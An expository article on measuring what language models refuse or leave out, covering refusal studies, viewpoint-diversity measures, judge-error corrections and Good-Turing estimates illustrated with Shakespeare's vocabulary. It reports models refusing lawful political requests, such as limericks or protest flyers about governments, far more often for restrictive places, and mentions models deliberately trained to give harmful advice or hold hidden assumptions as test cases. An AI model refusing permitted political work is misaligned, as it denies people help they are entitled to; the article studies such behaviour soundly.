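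However, the overall result rests on a comparison of only ten places, even though there were thousands of responses. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, with a 95% interval from 2.75 to 27. A cruder check based on rankings gives a similar result. The five restrictive places had the four highest refusal rates and the sixth highest. If the laws were unrelated to refusals, a ranking at least this lopsided in either direction would occur 1.6% of the time.

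Taiwan came fifth, which is the best evidence that speech laws are not the whole explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests to criticise Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Taiwan protects political speech, but it is in a bitter dispute with China over its status. Refusals may depend on how contentious a place seems, and its laws may be only one sign of that.

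Changing the place named in a prompt also changes the danger to the user, since protesting in Riyadh is riskier than protesting in London. When models advised against joining a protest in a restrictive place, 57% of their explanations mentioned "risk", compared with 12% for permissive places. The Board warns that models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable, but concern for the user's safety is at least as plausible a reason for this advice as deference to the government. That concern would not explain why models also refused to write limericks more often for restrictive places.

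The Board's refusals also include some silent omissions. It counted a flyer as a refusal if the text was neutral or praised its target, and a limerick if it contained nothing negative. Most refusals were short, explicit statements, but an auditor interested in silent omissions would want separate totals for the two kinds.

All the Board's prompts were in English. The same matching works across languages. In a university study described in ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. Its answer in English was that China is not generally considered one, while its answer in Chinese was that it depends on the definition.

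### Fictional towns

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used a more controlled version of the design. They wrote three versions of each request for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, covering 18 topics. One version was set in Chinese cities, one in cities in a foreign democracy, such as Washington and Atlanta, and one in the invented towns of Kingsport and Fairhaven. Only the place names and the word for the government changed.

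Chinese models refused the Chinese version much more often than the foreign or invented versions. Their refusal rates for the foreign and invented places were within ten percentage points of each other, so naming a place doesn't by itself cause refusals. The invented towns are a useful addition because they have no laws, history or disputes that a model could have learned about.

The study also shows that a comparison between models can be much weaker. Liu and colleagues compared four Chinese models with four American ones and found that the gap between the groups was 18.4 percentage points wider on political requests than on other harmful requests. But 17 of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four give a difference at least that large, so the *p*-value is 0.24. Adding more prompts would not help much with only eight models. The choice of models matters far less when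 each model serves as its own reference.

Models refused requests for help with organising people more often than requests that only expressed an opinion, even if the activity supported the government. The Board likewise found that most models refused requests for flyers more often than requests for limericks. Some of what looks like protection of a leader may therefore be reluctance to help with protests.

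Both studies mainly count refusals, but matched prompts can also reveal differences between answers that comply. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) asks models to argue for and against paired subjects, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism, then scores whether the tone and the amount of real help are consistent within each pair. Pairs of real people present the same difficulty as biographies, because a good case against Reagan uses different facts from a good case against Obama. The two answers can therefore differ in content even when the model treats both people equally.

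### Warnings about challenged books

If a model almost never refuses, a matched design has to measure something other than refusals. Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, questioned six models on 200 books that people had tried to remove from American schools and libraries, and on 200 others of similar date and genre. They used 17 prompts per book and collected 40,800 answers. Only 30 (0.07%) were refusals, and 27 of those concerned the challenged books.

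The models used warning phrases such as "mature content" and "explicit" in 44.6% of answers about challenged books and 33.3% of answers about other books. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest gap, at 15.3 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the smallest, at 8.4.

The prompt mattered more than the model. The gap was 19 points for a request to explain, in a library catalogue note, why a book had been challenged. It disappeared when the prompt asked for the most controversial or explicit scenes, since that question drew warnings about every book. (The two sets of results don't quite agree. The gaps for the 17 prompts average 9.1 points, while those for the six models average 11.2, although both cover the same answers.)

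Yu and colleagues interpret the gap as a shift from refusing to warning, but the gap alone doesn't show extra caution, because a model that described every book accurately would also produce one. By the paper's estimate, about 65% of the challenged books contain sexual content, compared with 5% of the others. An accurate catalogue note about a book challenged for explicit content will usually contain the word "explicit", which the keyword search counts as a warning.

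The models' answers understate the difference between the two groups, although the paper argues that they exaggerate it, citing the 87.5% of answers about challenged books that mention sexual content. Because 44.5% of answers about the other books also mention it, the difference in the answers is 43 percentage points, compared with a real difference of about 60. Some of those mentions may be assurances that a book has no sexual content, which a keyword search can't distinguish from warnings.

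DeepSeek and Qwen behaved much like the American models, which Yu and colleagues take as evidence against the influence of national regulation. But these books were controversial in American schools, and most have no obvious connection with Chinese politics, so books banned in China would be a fairer test.

The near absence of refusals also doesn't show whether models silently omit content. A model can write a lesson plan for a novel and leave out the theme people objected to. About 50 of the 200 challenged books drew objections over LGBTQ+ themes, and 24.6% of all answers about challenged books mention such themes. If every mention came from answers about those 50 books, about 98% of those answers would include one, leaving almost no room for omission. If many of the mentions came from answers about the other 150 books, the rate for the 50 would be much lower. Calculating separate mention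 rates for each book and prompt from the existing data would show where the mentions come from, and whether lesson plans in particular omit the theme.

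## Viewpoints missing from model answers

Searching for "explicit" or "mature content" finds warnings about books because they use a small set of phrases. Opinions are harder to search for because people word them in many ways. Of three readers who disliked a novel, one might call it a dud, another might say the ending let them down, and a third might say they gave up halfway. To find out whether a model leaves out a viewpoint, an auditor has to count ideas rather than words, usually by using another model when there are thousands of answers.

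### Splitting answers into claims

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026) counted the claims that 27 models made about 155 topics, including democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. They put each topic into 200 prompts, such as a request for an essay. Each model answered every prompt twice, once with extracts from web pages and once without them, which gave 1.7 million answers.

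Llama 3.1 70B then split the answers, three sentences at a time, into 70 million claims. The researchers used a smaller model to group claims that mean the same thing. This model judges whether one sentence entails another, meaning the second must be true if the first is. Two claims match only if each entails the other. "The Berlin Wall fell on 9 November 1989" entails "the Berlin Wall fell in 1989" but not the reverse, so they count as different claims. To save time, the program compared each claim only with the six most similar ones.

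An auditor can then treat each group of claims like a word. A group's mention rate is the share of answers that contain a claim from that group, and the tests for negative keywords also apply to groups.

Errors in both steps can look like omissions. Wright and colleagues tried three prompts for splitting. The one they chose lost an average of 0.25 relevant claims per three-sentence passage. Another lost 0.06, but the claims it produced were slightly worse (4.58 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.69). Their choice made sense for measuring variety, but the other prompt would be better for finding omissions, because a claim lost in splitting looks the same as a claim the model never made.

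In checks of the grouping, about 14% of the similar claims left out of a group belonged in it. That average is tolerable, but the errors may not be spread evenly. If a model always words a viewpoint in a way the program fails to match, the viewpoint's measured mention rate will be zero however often the model expresses it. Before reporting an omission, an auditor should read the model's claims that are closest in meaning to the missing one.

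### More variety, but less than a web search

Wright and colleagues measured variety with Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists apply to species. If *pᵢ* is the share of claims in group *i*, the diversity is exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*). The result is the number of equally common groups that would have the same diversity. Four equally common groups score 4. If one group contains 70% of the claims and the other three contain 10% each, the score is 2.6. Because rare claims take longer to turn up, the researchers first trimmed most samples to the same estimated completeness.

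Newer versions of Llama, Gemma and OpenAI's models generally gave more varied answers than older ones, but newer versions of Qwen did not. The most varied model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621, while the top 40 Google results for each topic averaged 3,110, or 19% more. Models gave more varied answers when they were given extracts from web pages. Small models also gave more varied answers than large ones.

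A higher score is not always an improvement, because false claims also count towards it. Small models tend to make more factual errors, which may explain part of their lead, though Wright and colleagues suggest instead that large models memorise more. If newer models phrase the same claim in more ways, errors in grouping claims will raise their scores too. The web search is also an imperfect human baseline, because it dates from January 2026, when models had already written part of the web.

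The score also doesn't show which claims are missing. A model could make a hundred new claims about the Berlin Wall and still leave out the same one as before. A comparison with Wikipedia comes closer to identifying omissions. The researchers matched the models' claims on topics from eight countries to articles in English and in the local language. The answers reflected significantly more of the English article's content for five countries, and more of the local article's content for none. The prompts were in English, so local-language prompts might give a different result.

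*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) used human book reviews as the reference. It drew on 1,500 Goodreads reviews for each of 100 books, all from 2017 or earlier, so no chatbot wrote them. A program grouped the sentences from 1,000 of these reviews into topics by meaning. The researchers also divided each book's reviews into five broader perspectives, based on each review's mix of topics. Five models then wrote 100 reviews of every book, first with a plain prompt and then in the role of a different invented person each time.

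| Model | Human topics covered, plain prompt | Human topics covered, personas | Perspectives covered, plain prompt | Perspectives covered, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.4% | 65.5% | 35.9% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 71.8% | 97.9% | 28.5% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 92.2% | 31.7% | 38.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.3% | 69.1% | 38.4% | 44.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 72.7% | 75.6% | 43.4% | 39.5% |

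When given personas, Gemini mentioned nearly every topic that people raised, so it could write about the ones it left out by default. But most of its reviews still fell into one or two of the five perspectives. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.1 mini's reviews were also more positive than human reviews, averaging 0.92 on a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.03.

The topic figures lack a human baseline. A topic that comes up in 1% of human reviews will be missing from 100 human reviews 37% of the time, so 100 people would not cover every topic either. The remaining 500 human reviews of each book could have provided this baseline.

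For perspectives, Majer and colleagues did use those 500 reviews, which covered 97.6% of them. The difference in sample size can't explain this gap, because a perspective found in only 5% of human reviews would be missing from a sample of 100 just 0.6% of the time. Review length might explain part of the gap. The researchers describe each review by how many sentences it has on each topic, so long reviews may be grouped together because they are long.

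Grouping by similarity can also put opposite opinions in the same group. Majer and colleagues found a sentence that shared its group's subject but had the opposite sentiment. If a group mixes complaints about an ending with praise for it, a model that only praises the ending will appear to cover both. Grouping by entailment should put the complaints and the praise in separate groups.

The findings of Wright and colleagues and Majer and colleagues are compatible, although they give different impressions of whether variety is shrinking. Wright and colleagues measured variety over time and found that it grew, while Majer and colleagues measured a gap at only one date, which cannot show a trend. In both studies, models were still less varied than the reference, and small models were often more varied than large ones.

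### "Time is a river"

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that models converge on the same ideas. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They plotted the answers by meaning in two dimensions and found a large cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

One study collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts and converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings align, with a maximum of 1. When one model answered the same prompt repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

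A claim that answers are too similar needs a null, the similarity expected without convergence. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated prompts are too easy a null, because any two sensible answers to the same prompt share a subject and much of their vocabulary. (The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated pairs only as a reference for the scale.) Using answers from the original study, Schaeffer and colleagues measured the similarity of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how they identified different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs were above 0.8.

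In the original study, 61.2% were above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times as many, so some convergence remains under the stricter null. The ratio is rough because the 61.2% appears to be a share of per-prompt averages, not individual pairs.

Schaeffer and colleagues then had a model label what each metaphor compares time to. Of the answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% compared time to a river, 4.5% to a thief and 3.3% to weaving. The answers therefore had one dominant idea and many rare ones, not two main clusters. A two-dimensional map can hide rare ideas, which are the ones an omission audit is meant to find.

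Of 750 new answers collected from 15 models, 132 listed several metaphors instead of choosing one. With these lists included, the answers were as varied as a set of 6.2 equally common ideas, compared with 1.9 when the lists were excluded. An auditor should decide in advance whether to count a viewpoint that appears only in a list of options.

Neither study shows how often people would compare time to a river, a metaphor at least as old as the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. The models would be reproducing a human habit if 80% of people chose it, but narrowing the range of human answers if only 30% did. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some human answers online but did not use them because they suspected that models had written most of these answers.

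People wrote older texts without help from language models, but rarely in response to the same prompt the models received. Goodreads reviewers, for example, chose which books to read and review, while the models had to review whatever they were given. The best baseline would be answers from people who received the same prompt and a similar length limit, and who were supervised so that they couldn't use a model.

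As with model answers, it takes about 150 human answers to be reasonably sure of finding a view that 2% of people hold. Three mentions in 150 human answers and none in 150 model answers would be weak evidence of an omission, because even if both groups mentioned the view equally often, all three mentions would come from the human answers 12% of the time. With 300 answers from each group and six mentions, all human, that probability drops to 1.5%.

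### Comparing models without a list of viewpoints

An auditor who doesn't know in advance which viewpoints to check can find candidates by comparing two models' answers with a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that represents a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features from a large set. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as mentions of dogs, so its activity can be used to label the text.

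In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) fed answers from different models to a single reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, and compared how often each feature was active. They found, for example, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models did. The same comparison can suggest omissions when a feature is common in most models' answers but rare in one model's.

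A subject can't appear in the results if the autoencoder has no feature for it. The autoencoder has 65,536 features, but the researchers found labels for only 61,521. They suggest this may be because Goodfire, the company that built it, removed many harmful features. An audit of sensitive subjects could therefore be missing the most relevant features.

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares this autoencoder method with a simpler one, in which a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, then groups and summarises them. Both methods produce statements of the form "Model A does X more", and these were about equally accurate when tested on 500 new prompts. When a new release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, the simpler method reported more tables, while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen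 characters. The simpler method's more general descriptions are likely to be more useful for finding missing viewpoints.

A difference between two models can be convincing even if it rarely appears. One test used a version of Qwen trained to give risky financial advice. The statement that this version gives harmful advice applied to only 17 of 500 new prompts (3.4%), but it was correct about which model did so in all 17. If the two models gave such advice equally often, all 17 cases would point to the same model about once in 65,000 tries. The trained model's answers were also much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496, so almost any viewpoint would seem to be missing from them.

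Both methods failed on a version of Gemma trained to assume that the user is a woman, because the assumption almost never showed in its answers to these prompts. Kempf and colleagues point out that their evaluation scores only the differences a method reports and can't count the ones it misses.

### When a judge reports 2% instead of zero

Once an auditor has a list of viewpoints, a judging model can check every answer for each of them, but the judge's errors affect the mention rate. Its sensitivity, *s*, is how often it detects a viewpoint in answers that contain it. Its false-positive rate, *f*, is how often it reports a viewpoint in answers that don't contain it.

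If a viewpoint's true mention rate is *p*, and the judge has sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*, the measured rate is *q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*. With a false-positive rate of 2%, a viewpoint that never appears has a measured rate of 2%.

| True mention rate | Rate the judge reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 19.6% |
| 50% | 46.0% |

If people mention a viewpoint 5% of the time and a model never does, the judge's estimates are 6.4% for people and 2% for the model. The model then seems to mention the viewpoint about a third as often as people do, rather than omitting it completely.

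Solving the equation for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For a reported rate of 6.4%, the estimate is (0.064 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 5%. If the judge reports less than 2%, the result is negative and the best estimate is zero.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the two error rates, which the auditor has to measure on answers that people have labelled. If the judge wrongly flags 4 of 200 answers that don't contain the viewpoint, its estimated false-positive rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 5.0%. A reported mention rate of 4% is then compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to about 3.6%.

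For rare viewpoints, it is simpler to read every answer the judge flags. If the judge flags 20 of 1,000 answers and none of them contains the viewpoint, all 20 are false positives and the auditor can discard them. The judge may still have missed some mentions, so the auditor should divide the rule-of-three bound by the judge's sensitivity. For 300 answers, this raises the bound from 1% to 1.1% if the sensitivity is 90%, and to 4% if it is 25%.

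### Asking a judge what is missing

Models have been surprisingly bad at reading a whole answer and identifying what it leaves out. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes. They gave 14 models both the original and the shortened version and asked them to list the missing lines.

The researchers used the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the missing lines and rarely names others. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning had the best average, 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on number sequences but only 30.9% on code changes. Added lines were much easier to find. Three models scored about 99% at finding lines inserted into poems, but between 30% and 74% at finding missing ones.

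Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism a model uses to look up relevant parts of its input, because a missing line leaves nothing to look up. When they put a marker wherever they had removed a line, scores rose by an average of 35.7%. An auditor can't add such markers without already knowing where the omissions are.

The scores come from early-2025 models and are a poor guide to current ones. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which reran the benchmark on 3,278 examples, cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet's original results only as a historical reference because the model has been discontinued. When the full original is available, an ordinary file-comparison program finds missing lines without error, so a judge is useful only when the wording may have changed.

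Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this harder case on notes of medical consultations. They made 500 pairs, each consisting of a complete note and a copy with one error. Across eight versions of a standard judging prompt, an LLM judge scored the flawed copy lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 50%.

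In practice, a judge sees one note without the complete version to compare it with. The best of the designs that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones. That difference of 1.8 percentage points is too small to be of much use, because it makes the correction formula multiply any sampling error by about 55. With 1,000 notes, the estimated share with omissions would have a standard error of about 45 percentage points.

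Listing the facts in the transcript first, then asking whether the note contains each one, helped more than changing the wording or taking several votes, neither of which made much difference. With this method, the judge flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete notes. A single prompt that told the judge to follow the same procedure and gave it room to reason flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Both methods still missed most omissions, especially of facts that the note repeated elsewhere.

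The eight standard designs ran without reasoning to keep costs low, so these results probably understate what a judge can do with more computation. Specific questions should also work better than general ones for viewpoints, because a question like "Does this answer say that the policy restricts free speech?" names a viewpoint to look for, while "Which viewpoints are missing?" leaves the judge to come up with them. The auditor then needs a good list of viewpoints, taken from human answers or other models, because the judge will check only for those on the list.

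### Rejected omissions in clinical notes

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, counted the errors of three commercial AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and write the notes. The scribes produced 565 notes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations. A model searched the notes for 11 kinds of problem, then once more for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them as important enough to review. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, and a third settled disagreements. This process left 618 accepted errors, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one accepted error.

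Omissions made up 23.1% of the accepted errors, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier human audits. The panel accepted 78 of the 1,284 candidates from the search for omissions (6.1%), compared with 24.6% of candidates from the search for invented facts. Either the scribes rarely omitted anything important, or the panel rejected real omissions.

To find out, Fox and colleagues had a model re-examine 40 rejected omissions with the full note in view.

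| Reason for the rejection | Cases |
|---|---|
| The missing fact was not important enough | 17 |
| The fact was stated elsewhere in the note | 10 |
| This kind of note did not require the fact | 9 |
| The panel was wrong to reject the omission | 3 |
| The fact was never in the transcript | 1 |

A physician reviewed ten of the rejections, gave an opinion on eight and agreed with the panel on all eight, including the three that the model had labelled as wrong. This is reassuring, but the sample is small and the physician was one of the paper's authors. The model that re-examined the rejections was also part of the panel.

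Whether the ten facts stated elsewhere count as omissions depends on the definition. If a patient's allergy appears in the history but not in the medication list, a doctor who reads only the list will miss it. If the sample is typical, about 300 of the 1,206 rejected candidates were facts stated elsewhere, nearly four times the number the panel accepted. Auditors of viewpoints must also decide whether a view is missing when an answer argues for the other side at length and mentions that view in its last sentence.

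The instructions to the judge mattered even more. Fox and colleagues gave the same model 1,295 of the candidate errors twice, with different instructions each time. The model accepted 9.3% when told to refute an error if that was at all defensible, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

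Clinicians seemed closer to the lenient standard. Two of them reviewed 13 errors that the panel had rated important but rejected, mixed with 33 that it had accepted. They called all 13 rejected errors genuine, but also 32 of the accepted ones, so they may have been inclined to agree with whatever they saw. Since the wording of the instructions can change a judge's results this much, an auditor who rewrites the judging prompt has to measure the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate again before applying the correction.

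## Shakespeare's unseen words

A judging model can check answers only for the viewpoints on its list. Statisticians can estimate how much a sample omits without such a list, using only how often each item appears in the sample. The best-known example is an estimate of Shakespeare's vocabulary.

In *Estimating the number of unseen species*, Efron and Thisted (1976) asked how many words Shakespeare knew but did not use. His known works contain 884,647 words in total and 31,534 different words, counting "girl" and "girls" as two. Of the different words, 14,376 occur exactly once and 4,343 twice.

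### Words that occur only once

The obvious estimate of a word's probability, its share of the sample, gives every unseen word a probability of zero, as Gale and Sampson point out, although a new text nearly always contains some of these words. I. J. Good published a better method in 1953. It came out of his work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, according to Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025) in *Besting Good–Turing*.

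Their method uses singletons, the words that occur exactly once. If we removed one word from Shakespeare's works, it would be new to a reader of the rest only if it was a singleton. This is true of 14,376 of the 884,647 words, so the probability that the next word he wrote would be new is about 1.6%, or one in 62. This is the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of all the words that have not appeared.

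A word with probability *p* is absent from *n* independent draws with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the expected missing mass is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* over all words. The expected number of singletons, divided by *n*, is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). The exponents differ by one because removing one word from the sample leaves *n* − 1 draws. The two sums are almost equal for a sample as large as Shakespeare's works.

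If a word chosen in advance does not appear in the works, the rule of three puts its probability below about 3.4 in a million. The combined probability of all the absent words is nearly 5,000 times that limit.

Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, gives a formula for the typical error. If *N*₁ items occur once and *N*₂ occur twice, the mean squared error is approximately

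(2*N*₂/*n* + (*N*₁/*n*)(1 − *N*₁/*n*)) / *n*

For Shakespeare, the typical error is 0.017 percentage points, so sampling error barely affects the 1.6% estimate. For a sample of 1,000, the typical error is at most about 2.5 percentage points, whatever the distribution.

Several recent papers improve on Good-Turing. In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, Lee and Böhme (2024) showed that Good-Turing is the first term of a longer formula with a much smaller bias. The full formula is too noisy to use directly, so they used a program to search for better combinations of the counts. The estimators it found had about 80% of Good-Turing's mean squared error, so their typical error was about 11% smaller. For Shakespeare, the second term of the formula changes the estimated missing mass by less than one part in a million.

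Han and colleagues estimate the probability of each item instead of the total probability of the unseen ones. Their method consistently beat Good-Turing on English texts and needs no hand-tuning. *Estimating the Missing Mass, Partition Function or Evidence* (2026) adapts Good-Turing to cases where the relative weights of the sampled items are known. *Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) extends Good-Turing to near-duplicates, which could help with variants such as "girl" and "girls". It gives the probability that a new item resembles one already seen a certain number of times, so it doesn't cover the missing mass.

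### At least 23,800 more words

A missing mass of 1.6% could be spread over a few thousand unseen words or over millions. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) therefore treats the total probability of unseen items and their number as separate problems.

A formula that the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984, now called Chao1, gives a minimum for the number. Suppose a word would occur *λ* times on average in a body of work this size. If its occurrences follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, it is absent with probability *e*^−*λ*, occurs once with probability *λe*^−*λ* and occurs twice with probability *λ*²*e*^−*λ*/2. Adding these up over all words gives the expected numbers of words seen zero times, once and twice, or *f*₀, *f*₁ and *f*₂. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products,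 then requires that *f*₁² is no more than *f*₀ × 2*f*₂. Rearranging gives the minimum:

*f*₀ ≥ *f*₁² / (2*f*₂) = 14,376² / (2 × 4,343) ≈ 23,800

The lower bound of 23,800 would be exact only if every word were equally common. English words vary widely in frequency, so the real number is probably well above that. Efron and Thisted used more of the counts and got a minimum of about 35,000. A more cautious allowance for sampling error lowers their minimum to 30,845.

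Word counts from Shakespeare's works can't set a maximum on how many words he knew. Efron and Thisted imagine that he knew a million more words, each so rare that it would turn up once in a million bodies of work like his. Only about one of them would appear in the works we have, so the counts would be practically the same whether or not he knew the other 999,999.

Choosing a model for the rare words doesn't solve this. A formula that the statistician R. A. Fisher devised for butterfly counts fits Shakespeare's word counts extremely well, but it predicts an unlimited vocabulary, and Efron and Thisted acknowledge that it must eventually fail.

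James Jackson tried a different method in *Words, words, words*, published in Significance. He treated each play as a list of words and estimated Shakespeare's total vocabulary from the overlap between lists, much as ecologists estimate fish populations by catching, marking and releasing fish. *Macbeth* and *Hamlet* alone gave an estimate of 10,618 words, about a third of the number Shakespeare is known to have used. The two-play formula assumes that all words are equally likely to appear, but common words such as "the" increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. Adding *Romeo and Juliet* raised the estimate to 79,231, and then adding *The Merchant of Venice* lowered it to 58,044. Across three groups of plays, estimates from three or four plays ranged from about 18,000 to 79,000.

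### A second body of work

It is much easier to predict how many new words would appear if someone discovered another 884,647 words by Shakespeare. Good and a colleague, Toulmin, had published a formula for this in 1956. If *n*₁ words occur once, *n*₂ twice and so on, the prediction is

*n*₁ − *n*₂ + *n*₃ − *n*₄ + …

The alternating signs come from a series expansion. A word with an average of *λ* occurrences is absent from the first body of work and present in the second with probability *e*^−*λ*(1 − *e*^−*λ*), which expands to *e*^−*λ*(*λ* − *λ*²/2 + *λ*³/6 − …). Apart from the signs, the terms are the probabilities that the word occurs exactly once, twice, three times and so on in the first body of work. Summing each term over all words gives the expected values of *n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃ and the rest.

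*Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) traces the problem to the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years and then asked Fisher how many new species he would find in another two. Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice and 44 three times, and the series 118 − 74 + 44 − … gives an estimate of 75 new species.

The estimate for Shakespeare is 11,430 new words, with a standard error of 178. This error applies to the expected number of new words, but the actual number would also vary by chance. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) shows how to include that variation. Its formula gives a 95% prediction interval of about 11,020 to 11,840, assuming words are independent draws.

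For a second sample *t* times as large as the first, the series becomes *n*₁*t* − *n*₂*t*² + *n*₃*t*³ − …. The table shows the prediction after each of the first six terms.

| Terms used | Half as large | Equal | Twice as large | Ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,188 | 14,376 | 28,752 | 143,760 |
| 2 | 6,102 | 10,033 | 11,380 | −290,540 |
| 3 | 6,389 | 12,325 | 29,716 | 2.0 million |
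| 4 | 6,297 | 10,862 | 6,308 | −12.6 million |
| 5 | 6,330 | 11,905 | 39,684 | 91.7 million |
| 6 | 6,317 | 11,068 | −13,884 | −745 million |

The first two predictions settle down, but the last two swing more and more widely because the powers of *t* magnify the random variation in the counts. If one more word had occurred nine times, the prediction would be 1 higher for a sample of the same size, 512 higher for one twice as large and a billion higher for one ten times as large.

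Efron and Thisted reduced the swings by averaging the predictions over different stopping points. For a sample ten times as large, averaging over the first nine terms gives 45,188 new words with a standard error of 3,994. With 19 terms, the standard error is 702,566. Even the smaller error is misleading, because it leaves out any bias from dropping the later terms. The lowest and highest predictions they found compatible with the counts were 11,205 and 11,732 for a sample of the same size, but 34,640 and 86,600 for one ten times as large. Orlitsky and colleagues later generalised the averaging method into a family of smoothed estimators, which other researchers have applied to language models.

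No formula can avoid this entirely. Eriksson shows that when the second sample is no larger than the first, the simple series has a worst-case mean squared error at most twice that of the best possible method. As the second sample grows beyond that size, extra text reduces the error less. The rates in *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) imply that halving the worst-case error takes about four times as much text when the two samples are the same size, eight times as much when the second is twice as large as the first, and 2,000 times as much when it is ten times as large.

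### "Shall I die?"

In November 1985, the *Sunday Times* printed a love poem that begins "Shall I die? Shall I fly" and asked whether Shakespeare wrote it (Vickers, 2009, *Prologue. Gary Taylor finds a poem*). Gary Taylor, an editor of the Oxford edition of Shakespeare, had come across it in the Bodleian Library. Other scholars were unconvinced, and one quoted in Time's *Shall I Die?* called it "second-rate, hack work".

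Thisted and Efron tested the poem in a 1987 paper. It has 429 words, so *t* is 429 / 884,647, or about 0.0005, and only the first term of the series matters. The prediction is 14,376 × 429 / 884,647, or 6.97 new words, which is the missing mass multiplied by the length of the poem. They found nine new words, and if 6.97 is the right average, nine or more would turn up about 27% of the time.

The poem also has more rare words overall than the method predicts, with 118 that occur fewer than 100 times in Shakespeare's works against an expected 95. Thisted and Efron allowed for this excess in their formal test, and the adjustment raised the expected number of new words to 8.66. They ran the same test on seven other samples of Elizabethan verse. The online tutorial *Shakespear's New Poem* (2021) reproduces the results.

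| Sample | New words found | New words expected |
|---|---|---|
| "Shall I die?" | 9 | 8.66 |
| Shakespeare, *Cymbeline* | 7 | 7.13 |
| Shakespeare, Puck's verses | 1 | 3.98 |
| Shakespeare, "The Phoenix and the Turtle" | 14 | 7.89 |
| Shakespeare, fourth sample | 7 | 8.21 |
| Ben Jonson | 8 | 7.14 |
| Christopher Marlowe | 10 | 10.12 |
| John Donne | 17 | 8.06 |

The test distinguishes Donne, but not Jonson or Marlowe, from Shakespeare, and one of Shakespeare's poems has nearly twice the expected number of new words. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that Shakespeare wrote "Shall I die?".

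Thisted and Efron had more confidence in a third test, which checks whether a poem's surplus or shortage of words changes with their rarity. The estimated slope should be zero for Shakespeare. "Shall I die?" passed with a slope of −0.075 and a standard error of 0.09. But the slope was −0.138 for Donne's poem and −0.127 for Shakespeare's "The Phoenix and the Turtle", so this test also barely separates the two. Thisted and Efron concluded only that "Shall I die?" was consistent with Shakespeare's authorship.

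The result also depends on what counts as a word. Sams and Matthews note in *On the use of Thisted & Efron's technique to determine authorship* that the poem uses "bare" as a noun, which Shakespeare does nowhere else. The word list behind the test ignores parts of speech, so "bare" counts as a word he used 59 times. The Oxford edition's version of the poem has ten new words instead of nine. Sams and Matthews never published their draft, and Matthews later said it contained major errors, so its calculations deserve less trust than these examples.

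### Independent draws from a fixed distribution

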